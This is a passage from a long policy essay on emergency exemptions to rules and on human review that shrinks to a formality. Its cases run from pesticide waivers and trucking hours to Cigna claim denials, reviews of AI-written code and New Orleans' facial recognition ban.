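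Emergency exemptions can end abruptly, as France's did for neonicotinoids. A 2016 French law banned these pesticides more broadly than the EU did. In 2020 virus yellows cut the national beet harvest by about 30 per cent, and that December Parliament allowed treated beet seed until July 2023. The government issued permits for 2021 and 2022 and was preparing a third when the CJEU ruled. It dropped the plan within days. Growers who had expected another season of treated seed had a few weeks to change their plans before sowing.

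Pressure for exemptions then shifted to acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU still permits but French law forbids. In July 2025 Parliament passed the Duplomb law, which would have allowed exemptions for it. More than two million people signed a petition against the law. In August 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the exemption because Parliament had not limited it tightly enough. It was not restricted to one crop and had no fixed end date, unlike the beet exemption the council had upheld in 2020.

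Britain kept the 2018 ban after leaving the EU, and the CJEU's ruling did not bind it. The government approved thiamethoxam for sugar beet in England four years in a row, but growers could sow treated seed only if forecast virus infection passed a threshold.

| Season | Forecast share of crop infected | Threshold for use | What growers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8% | 9% | Treated seed stayed off the fields |
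| 2022 | 69% | 19% | Sow treated seed |
| 2023 | 68% | 63% | Sow treated seed |
| 2024 | 83% | 65% | Sow treated seed |

The threshold prevented use of the exemption in 2021, after a cold winter had killed many aphids. The forecast exceeded it every year after that, even when the government more than tripled it. In January 2025 a new government refused the next application, so the British exemption also ended at renewal. The British decision was political, and a later minister could decide differently.

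### Truck drivers' hours

American truck drivers carrying goods may normally drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and must finish driving within 14 hours of starting work. On 13 March 2020 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which sets these limits, lifted them nationwide for the first time, for drivers carrying pandemic relief supplies. Demand had surged, with hospitals needing medical supplies and shops running out of food.

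The agency renewed the waiver repeatedly, changing the list of goods it covered as shortages changed. From September 2021 it asked carriers that relied on the waiver to report their use each month. The waiver ended on 14 October 2022, after 31 months, and the ordinary limits applied again. The nature of the emergency that justified it had changed long before then. Carriers had grown used to the flexibility, but they had bought no special machinery that the old rule would make useless, so returning to the ordinary limits was probably easier for them than it would have been for a clothier with a gig mill.

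The waiver never exempted drivers from holding a commercial licence or taking drug and alcohol tests. A carrier could not send out a tired driver, and it had to give at least ten hours off to any driver who asked for immediate rest. This last protection depended on the driver speaking up, whereas the ordinary limit applies whether or not the driver admits to being tired.

In October 2023 the FMCSA narrowed the automatic relief from safety rules that carriers get when they help in a regional emergency declared by a governor. The relief had lasted up to 30 days and covered a long list of rules, including some on vehicle inspection that had nothing to do with speed of delivery. The new rule limited it to driving hours and cut the period to 14 days, though the agency had first proposed five. The 30-day period still applies to emergencies that the president declares, and carriers can still ask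 for extensions.

Automatic relief lets people respond to an emergency such as a flood without first filling in forms. The American directive on autonomous weapons has a comparable exception for saturation attacks. But automatic relief also means the authority doesn't have to explain why the rule should be relaxed in a particular case. Limiting the relief to a short period means that question has to be reconsidered sooner.

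### YouTube sends its reviewers home

YouTube is a counterexample, because in 2020 it increased automation under pressure and then partly reversed the change. No law required people to review its videos, but human reviewers normally checked most of the videos its software flagged before they were removed. When the pandemic emptied its review offices in March 2020, YouTube announced that software would remove more videos without human review and warned that some removals would be mistaken.

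YouTube's own transparency figures show what followed.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose roughly in line with removals, but their success rate doubled. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either miss more harmful videos or remove more harmless ones, and in areas such as child safety and violent extremism it deliberately chose to remove too much. The company generally did not penalize channels for videos that no person had reviewed, which made mistaken removals less damaging to the people who had posted the videos.

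In September 2020, YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back human reviewers because the software was less precise. Removals fell to just under 8 million in the July–September quarter. The departure from YouTube's usual use of human reviewers had lasted about six months and ended before it became routine.

Appeals are an imperfect measure of error. Fewer than 3 per cent of the second-quarter removals were appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they believe a removal was wrong, so it does not follow that half of all removals were mistaken. Appeals also do not reveal harmful videos that stayed up. Still, they gave YouTube a quick, public count of mistakes that it could compare with the previous quarter. An exemption is easier to end when the people it harms can find out and object. The patent examiners in the earlier study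 had no comparable count, because an applicant who receives an undeserved patent does not complain.

Restoring human review was also easier because YouTube's reviewers were still on its payroll and would eventually return to work. An organisation that had dismissed them would have had to recruit and train replacements first. Software continued to find most of the videos that YouTube removed, but human reviewers again checked a larger share of them.

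### What it should cost to leave a rule

Many trade agreements contain an escape clause that lets a government temporarily raise a tariff when imports suddenly hurt a domestic industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that such a clause can help keep an agreement alive, and that governments facing uncertain political pressure at home do better with it, as long as they have to give something up to use it.

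Suppose, as a simplified example, that two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low. In an ordinary year, a government would gain 2 units of political benefit by breaking the agreement. In one year out of ten, an industry is in such trouble that the government would gain 15 units. Open cheating ends the agreement, and the government that cheated loses 12 units in future trade.

Without an escape clause, the government keeps its word in ordinary years, when cheating would gain it 2 and lose it 12, but cheats in the first bad year, when the gain rises to 15. The agreement lasts ten years on average. If using an escape clause carries a penalty of 1, the government uses it every year and never applies the low tariff. If the penalty is 6, the government keeps the tariff low in ordinary years and uses the clause in bad ones, when it gains 15 − 6 = 9, compared with 15 − 12 = 3 from cheating,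 so the agreement survives. Any penalty between 2 and 12 gives this result. Above 12, the government would rather cheat than use the clause, so the clause has no effect.

A government that uses an escape clause in a trade agreement often has to compensate the other country or accept its retaliation. Its willingness to do so shows that it is under real pressure and intends to return to the agreement. According to the theory, governments will also sign stricter agreements if they know they can get out in a crisis, so the clause may be worth having even though it permits some trade protection that a perfectly kept agreement would not.

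Applied to the cases here, the theory gets mixed results.

| Departure | What it cost the user | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Woollen statutes, 1803–1809 | Nothing beyond lobbying | Repeal |
| EU neonicotinoids, 2018–2023 | An application for each use, lasting 120 days at most | Court ruling |
| British neonicotinoids, 2021–2024 | A yearly application and limits on later crops | Ministers refused to renew |
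| US truck hours, 2020–2022 | Little at first, then a monthly report | Expiry |
| YouTube, 2020 | Mistaken removals and appeals | The company restored human review |

The woollen case fits well because the suspension was free and covered everyone, and clothiers used it continuously until Parliament dropped the rule. YouTube fits less closely, since the company bore some of the consequences of its own mistakes and had a reason to stop.

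The truck waiver fits the theory badly because it put almost no burden on carriers, yet it ended and the ordinary rule came back. The British pesticide exemption fits badly for the opposite reason. From 2022 onwards, growers who sowed treated seed could not plant flowering crops in the same field for 32 months. That was a real burden, but growers still wanted the exemption every year. The burden may have been too light, or the disease may have been that bad each spring. Without a measure of what the growers stood to lose, we can't use the theory to tell which explanation is right.

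Domestic exemptions also lack the threat of retaliation that comes with tariffs. A country that raises a tariff may see its trading partner raise one in return. Bees harmed under a pesticide exemption cannot respond, and other motorists rarely know that a tired truck driver is using a waiver. The official who grants a domestic exemption is also usually not the person who uses it, so a burden on the user does little to restrain an official who finds refusal politically painful. In the pesticide cases, outsiders with the power to block exemptions did more to limit them than the burden of using them did. These outsiders were the CJEU, the Constitutional Council and, in Britain, a new government with different priorities.

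Charging for exemptions could still help if the charge were well designed. An agency that wants to let a machine decide cases during a backlog might have to pay for a person to recheck a random sample afterwards, or fund enough extra reviewers to make the next request unnecessary. The charge could also rise with each renewal, or the permitted amount of automation could shrink, as the permitted amount of the fumigant methyl bromide did under its critical-use exemptions. The woollen suspension had no such feature, and it cost the clothiers no more in its sixth year than in its first.

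### A part that nobody may waive

Another way to limit an emergency exemption is to decide beforehand which rules it cannot suspend. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which sets standards for training American hospital doctors, did this in March 2020. Its rules normally cover things such as which departments residents (trainee doctors) must work in and how many procedures they must perform. Hospitals overwhelmed by Covid patients needed to move residents to wherever they were useful.

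The ACGME allowed hospitals to declare a pandemic emergency status that suspended most of these requirements. Residents still needed adequate supervision, protective equipment, and training for the work, and the usual limits on their hours still applied. The main limit is 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) and the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) faced the same surge in the same month, and both had rules to protect the public from exhausted workers. The FMCSA lifted its limit on hours but kept other safeguards, while the ACGME kept its limit on hours and lifted almost everything else. One possible reason is that hospitals could gain a lot by moving staff to where they were needed, such as sending a dermatology resident to a Covid ward, without making them work longer. A trucking firm with a fixed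 number of drivers could carry more mainly by having each one drive longer, which the limit on hours prevented.

The ACGME's limit remained in force on paper, but how well hospitals obeyed it is harder to establish. Residents largely record their own hours, and reporting a breach may put their own training programme's accreditation at risk. Even so, hospitals, unlike trucking firms, could not cite the emergency as permission to run longer shifts.

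The same approach suits limits on automated decisions. A rule could let an agency simplify its forms, borrow staff or postpone minor cases during a backlog, but still require a minimum time for human review. Without these legal ways to cope, managers would have to choose between letting the queue become unmanageable and quietly breaking the rule.

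## Human approval that shrinks to a formality

A manager who must meet a deadline and follow a human approval rule can do both by letting reviewers spend less time on each approval. The rule usually requires a signature but seldom specifies how long the reviewer must spend, what they must examine, or what protects them if they refuse.

When time is short, reviewers tend to cut back on refusals first because, as with the patent examiners, refusals take more work. Suppose an approval takes one minute and a refusal takes fifteen. A reviewer who must decide 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 80 minutes left after giving each case one minute. Each refusal takes an extra 14 minutes, so the reviewer has time for only five. If 40 of the 400 cases are wrong, at least 35 will be approved, however alert the reviewer is and without anyone ordering it. At a quota of 450, the reviewer has time for only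 two refusals.

Overriding an algorithm can also be risky for the person who does it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes how people blame social workers for ignoring the data if they override a predictive algorithm and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. Blame for an override is probably harder to share, because the override is one person's decision.

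### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half of the American states, a lender must go to court to take a home. An employee usually swears an affidavit stating, from personal knowledge, what the borrower owes. These cases surged after the housing crash, and by the end of 2010 about 2.4 million mortgages were in foreclosure.

Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. If he did nothing else for eight hours a day, he had about a minute for each. He said he did not read the affidavits through or check that the exhibits were attached. A Wells Fargo employee testified that she signed as many as 500 papers a day in about two hours, or 14 seconds each, and checked little more than her own name and title.

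GMAC called the fault procedural and said the facts in its affidavits were accurate. Wells Fargo also stood by its foreclosures, while preparing to file additional affidavits in about 55,000 cases. Both companies were mostly right about the debts. For the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), federal bank examiners read about 2,800 files at 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle defaults, and found that the borrowers were seriously behind. They also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for reasons that someone reading the file might have noticed, such as a bankruptcy filing or military service that protected the home.

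In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required signers to review the evidence behind each affidavit, which the old rule had in effect already required. It came closer to addressing the cause by also barring servicers from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

### Denials in batches

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. It checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's condition isn't on the list, former employees said, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs denials in batches without opening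 the patient's file.

Internal records showed that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 such denials over two months of 2022, or 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed.

Cigna adopted this system without a surge in claims forcing it to. Under the older process, in which a nurse screened a claim and a doctor then reviewed it, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many of the smaller bills. Batch signatures nearly eliminated that cost. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to turn down about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4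 million, or $135 a claim. The older kind of review would have cost more than that, so the denials were worth making only if nobody examined them properly.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found it hard to believe that PXDX was meant to speed up payment, because the company had been paying these claims before. Two Cigna members later sued in California, where insurers must investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding.

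Appeals exposed YouTube's mistaken removals and could in principle expose bad denials too, but Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Many patients will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without the test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the blood test.

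### Twenty seconds a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on Lavender, a system he said the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he explains that the program rated each of Gaza's more than two million people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The military treated anyone above a threshold as a target. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. An officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) handled dozens of names a day and claimed to have added only "a stamp of approval".

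Review was reportedly slower before the war, when several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to sources who spoke to the *Guardian* and were cited in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders demanded more targets, faster. At its peak the system listed 37,000 people. Reviewing them all would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

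More time would not have helped much if officers had still checked only the target's sex. Ynetnews reports that the military approved wide use of Lavender after random sampling put its accuracy at 90 per cent. If that rate held across the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking their sex could remove any women among them, but not male civilians whom the system had mistaken for militants.

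The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

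The two accounts of the review can both be true, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant.

### Green's objection, and an answer to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise public-sector algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and judge a system's accuracy poorly. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame from the agency that chose it to the person who signed off on its output.

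Htin gives an example of blame shifting to the human operator. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, was charged with negligent homicide. The legitimising effect is harder to demonstrate, because nobody knows which systems an agency would have dropped without the promise of a human check. Still, the IDF relied heavily on its analysts' independent checks when it answered questions about Lavender, and Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature.

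One answer to Green is Htin's argument that most of this oversight could not have worked, because the laws require a human to be present but not to be capable of overseeing. Judges could be required to enter their own reasoning before they see a risk score, so that the score does not anchor them. Operators could practise on the system's failures as well as on its normal running. Htin would have courts treat it as negligent to put a person in the loop without such preparation. The test would be the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The formula would easily justify a few hundred dollars of review before an air strike, but probably not on a $135 claim, though Cigna could have spent less by paying the claim.

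Green would let an agency rely on human oversight if it first produced evidence that the oversight worked and then won public approval for the plan. He would keep the system switched off until that evidence existed, whereas the usual practice is to switch it on and appoint a reviewer.

### A hundred slides a day

American cervical cancer screening is a fairly good test of whether specifying and measuring the conditions of human review can protect it. In a Pap test, a screener searches a slide of cervical cells for any that look abnormal. Most slides are normal, so a screener can hurry for years before anyone notices. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and let them read up to four times as many a year as experts advised. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year.

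Under the resulting rules, one person may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours screening that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The cap applies to a screener's total across all employers.

A cap on slides alone would have been weak protection, since a tired or careless screener can miss things at any speed. The rules therefore make 100 slides the absolute maximum and require supervisors to set each screener's own limit based on performance and to reconsider it at least every six months. Someone else must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases that each screener passed as negative. When a patient turns out to have a serious lesion, the laboratory must recheck her negative slides from the previous five years. Screeners also take a yearly test on slides with known answers, although the national testing programme did not begin until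 2005.

Automation later loosened the cap without anyone repealing it. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration approved an imaging system that selects 22 small areas of each slide for the screener. If all 22 look normal, the screener need not examine the rest. Regulators count a slide as half when only those areas are examined, so one person may legally screen up to 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each. In a small study of the system, Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that screeners became significantly less accurate above 100 slides a day. The American Society of Cytopathology, a professional body, later recommended an average of no more than 70 a day, but this limit is voluntary.

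The rule gives some support to the answer to Green. Nobody can say how much the cap achieved by itself, because it arrived with the rescreening requirement and laboratories also adopted better ways of preparing slides. The cap has probably been easier to keep since 2012, when national guidelines settled on a smear every three years for most women instead of every year. But a laboratory that follows the rules learns some of what each screener misses. None of the accounts of Cigna, GMAC or Lavender suggests that anyone tried to learn this about the reviewers there.

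Cytology also has an advantage over many AI systems because the screener can see the abnormal cells. Htin notes that some diagnostic systems rely on pixel patterns that people cannot see. A doctor given five minutes instead of one still could not see those patterns.

### Reading code that machines write

Programmers normally ask a colleague to approve a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), before it goes into shared software, since a bad change can crash a service or let an attacker in. AI has greatly increased the number of changes awaiting approval. Bennison (2026), in *What's the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?*, argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reading it, and that people read no faster than before. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams that used AI heavily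 merged 98 per cent more pull requests and that review time rose by 91 per cent. The rise suggests that reviewers were not approving everything at once, but it doesn't show that they read more carefully, since changes may just have waited longer for someone to open them.

Companies that develop AI face the same problem with the code that goes into their next models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents now write and run code and carry out experiments, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but that, by the company's figure,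 about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

We can learn very little from that figure about the quality of review. It measures how far AI can work alone, and a person who steered a change may have rewritten half of it or typed one sentence of instructions. It doesn't measure how long reviewers spent, how often they rejected a change, or how many faults they missed. The other 12 per cent may also have been reviewed, because someone could have read and approved a change that needed no steering.

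The share could also stay the same while review got worse. If a team goes from 1,000 changes a week to 3,000 and people still take part in 88 per cent of them, the number needing human attention rises from 880 to 2,640. With the same staff working the same hours, each of those changes gets a third as much time.

One night's work at Google provides more direct evidence, though only a little. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) left the model unattended for 11 hours to look for ways to speed up a code library with nearly 17,000 automated tests. Human reviewers then accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four, so they evidently had the time and authority to refuse. But the post accompanied the model's launch. Six proposals are also few enough to read properly, so the case doesn't show whether the same reviewers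 would reject 400 out of 600.

### Signs an outsider could measure

Regulators, courts and researchers cannot watch reviewers think, but they could ask for three numbers.

| Sign | What to compare it with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | The time it takes to read the file | Reviewers can leave a file open, and an average can hide cases that got no attention |
| Refusal rate | The machine's error rate, from a careful separate sample | An accurate machine needs few refusals, and reviewers can refuse at random to meet a target |
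| Share of planted errors caught | The share that the same people catch when unhurried | Reviewers may recognise the planted cases, or pay attention only during tests |

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but it is conclusive only at the extremes. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, while five minutes might be enough for one file and too little for another. Organisations often have the data already. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had cleared, and the public learned of it only because journalists saw the spreadsheet.

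The refusal rate limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer refuses a share *r*, the reviewer catches at most *r*/*e* of the errors, and fewer if some refusals are mistakes. A reviewer who refuses 1 per cent of cases lets through at least nine errors in ten if the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but might catch every error if it is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time. A published refusal rate therefore can't be used to judge whether review is working unless the machine's error rate is also known.

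Organizations can test reviewers directly by planting errors for them to catch. Airport X-ray software routinely does this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners at fully staffed airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

The method would suit code review well, because a company can insert a known fault into a proposed change and remove it before release. The sample has to be reasonably large, because a team that catches 40 of 50 planted faults scores 80 per cent on the test, but its true catch rate could plausibly lie between 67 and 89 per cent. Repeating the test as the number of changes grows would show whether attention was slipping. Planting a false name on a live list of bombing targets would be indefensible, since a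 reviewer who missed it might get someone killed. Armed forces would have to test their reviewers on old cases instead, mixed into exercises run at wartime speed.

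## Police facial recognition bans during crime waves

A ban has no approval step for busy staff to rush, but lawmakers can repeal part of it during a crisis, or someone it doesn't bind can do the prohibited work. Both happened to the ban on police facial recognition in New Orleans.

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of faces, such as mug shots or driving licence photos. Police mostly use it after a crime, to identify a suspect caught on camera. Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watch list, so officers can pursue a match immediately. In both uses, the software only suggests a name. But according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), police have at times arrested people on a match without independent evidence, so the match in effect determined who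 was arrested. At least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested this way. In one case, described in Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023), a sheriff's office near New Orleans obtained a warrant for the wrong man over stolen purses, and he spent a week in jail in Georgia.

### The ban of December 2020

New Orleans banned facial recognition a month after a local newsroom reported that the city's police had been using it despite years of denials. The department had no software of its own, and before the ban detectives were already sending photos to a state police intelligence office, known as a fusion centre, for these searches. Emails obtained by the ACLU of Louisiana (2020), a civil liberties group, show requests going back to 2018. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known.

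The city council passed the ban six to one. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that it covered both the technology and "information derived from" it, which should have prevented its use through the fusion centre. But another clause let the city use evidence from facial recognition if no city official had generated it, requested it or known about its creation. The council had also dropped an earlier plan for regular reports on the city's whole surveillance system.

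Ferguson wanted time to write a policy instead. He compared the software to publishing a suspect's photo, which also leads some people to name the wrong person. But someone who phones in a tip usually knows the person they name, whereas the software searches a huge database of strangers, some of whom look alike. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance, a local campaign group, thought a year's delay would not fix the software's racial bias, but he was angrier that the city had misled the council.

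### Partial repeal in 2022

New Orleans soon came under pressure to lift its ban on facial recognition. Homicide reports over two years were 67 per cent higher than in the previous two, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022), and the police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. Halfway through 2022 the city led the country in murders, according to *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade group that represents surveillance companies. A coalition of more than a hundred local businesses and groups campaigned to lift the ban. So did Jason Williams, who had helped write it as a council member and had since become the district attorney. He told the council that facial recognition could be a "force multiplier" for the police.

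On 21 July 2022, the New Orleans City Council voted 4–2 to let the police use facial recognition again, about nineteen months after the ban took effect. *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* says that the police and the measure's sponsors both admitted they had no evidence it would reduce violence.

The new rules still banned most uses. Officers could request a search only to investigate a violent crime or find a missing person, and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool" in public places. They had to send a still image to the fusion centre, which returned a name only if two trained examiners agreed on the match. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, also forbade arrests based only on a match and a line-up. This is a sensible precaution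 because a witness may well pick out the same lookalike that the software found.

In August 2022 the council unanimously passed a second ordinance, written by members who had opposed the repeal, requiring police to report their searches. In the first reported period, October 2022 to July 2023, officers made 15 requests. They cancelled one, and another was refused because it concerned identity fraud. The other 13 led to searches, which produced five possible matches. Two were bad matches, in a third case police arrested somebody else, and the last two cases were still open. Nobody the software had identified had been arrested.

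After regaining access to facial recognition, detectives ran only thirteen searches in nine months, about one every three weeks, in a city that had recently led the country in murders. Investigators complained to auditors that the process took too long and often found no match. By spring 2025, police records showed one case in which a search had led to an arrest.

### The cameras the rule did not cover

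Officers also had a faster source, a non-profit camera network called Project NOLA that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Lagarde traces the idea to the severe police shortage after Hurricane Katrina. The network has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and around 200 of them can recognise faces. From early 2023 it sent alerts to an app on officers' phones with the name and location of a possible match.

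| | Search through the state | Alert from Project NOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A detective, with an image from a case | The camera, when a face resembles one on the watch list |
| Human check before police hear | Two trained examiners must agree | None for the automatic alerts |
| Arrests by spring 2025 | One | At least 34, by the network's own count |
| Reported to the council | Yes | No |

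As the last row shows, the council's figures covered the slow method but not the one officers preferred. Nobody can verify the 34 arrests, because neither the city nor Project NOLA keeps a full public record. Lagarde says he publicises only a small fraction of his successful matches, while police sergeant David Barnes says Lagarde sometimes overstates the part his technology played. At least four of the people arrested faced only non-violent charges, for which the ordinance would not have allowed a search.

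Williams compared Lagarde's alerts to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local crime watchdog, argues in *Face Value* that "technically, no law was broken", because the ordinance lets police use facial recognition they neither requested nor controlled. In *Project Dystopia*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, calls the arrangement a clear violation because the ordinance allowed searches only in specific violent cases.

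The neighbour comparison is weakest where officers asked for help. In 2024 a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde still images. By Lagarde's account, he found better footage, used facial recognition to get a possible name, and put the man on the watch list once police had a warrant. A few days later a camera detected the man and officers arrested him. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition. Barnes says the detective had asked only for video. Even if he is right, police received the result of a search they could not legally have requested for a snatched phone.

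Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a government one because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. That gives bar owners and shopkeepers a say, but not the people walking past. He also decides who goes on the watch list, which held about 250 people by late 2025. Some were wanted by the authorities, and others he was tracking on his own initiative. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, points out that a private group does not have to hand over information about its matches, even when it could be critical evidence in court.

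### A pause with gaps

On 8 April 2025, Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent since 2023, told Project NOLA to turn off the automatic alerts to police after a captain questioned whether they were legal. The Washington Post had been requesting records about the alerts since February. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. This put a person back between the camera and the police, but the ordinance did not bind Project NOLA's staff.

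*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union, describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025. Matthew Wollenweber, the privacy researcher who obtained the emails, complained to the police department. The department dismissed his complaints, saying that sending a photo to someone who runs facial recognition was not a "use" of facial recognition. On that reading, the rule covers almost nothing that an officer can get someone else to do. The emails stop in November, so Stanley is inferring that the practice continued into 2026.

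Lawmakers did not approve the arrangement or clearly forbid it. Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have expanded what the police could do, but Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 for further study. One practical difficulty was that if the city had to log every scan, as it does for individual searches, hundreds of live cameras could generate millions of entries a quarter, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

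Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run system, because "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana says that idea stalled over fears that federal or state authorities would take over the system, especially for immigration enforcement. This left the city with a private network that its own rules did not govern. Critics of facial recognition had good reasons to oppose a public system, but blocking it did not remove the cameras on Bourbon Street.

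By December 2025, New Orleans police had regained access to Project NOLA's cameras but not to its live alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended*. The 2022 rules still applied. The network was still running in August 2026, when Current Affairs published *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. A month later, New Orleans became the latest city to refuse money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*.

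### Effects on crime and staffing

Violent crime in New Orleans fell after 2022, but the magazine Reason points out that it also fell in most large American cities that had no live facial recognition. The official searches were far too few to explain the drop. Project NOLA's 34 arrests average a little over one a month, and some of those people might have been caught anyway. A proper test would need a log of every alert, including the wrong ones, and of what officers did next. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, says in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* that no such log is public.

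Facial recognition can help in particular cases. Kirkpatrick said that when ten prisoners escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, it identified one of them the same day.

There is even less sign that repealing the ban relieved the shortage of officers. An independent review of the 2025 New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street, published almost three years after the repeal, still found the police understaffed. It suggested that the city consider drones and better software, but did not recommend facial recognition. Live alerts may save detectives time in finding people, but on busy days the cameras produce hundreds of hits, and somebody has to check whether each one is the right person.

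By 2025 violent crime was at historic lows, yet the police were asking for wider powers than the council had granted when killings were at their peak. They and other supporters now cited the attack and the jailbreak, much as supporters of the truck drivers' waiver had kept requesting it for new reasons.

### Other bans, and one in force

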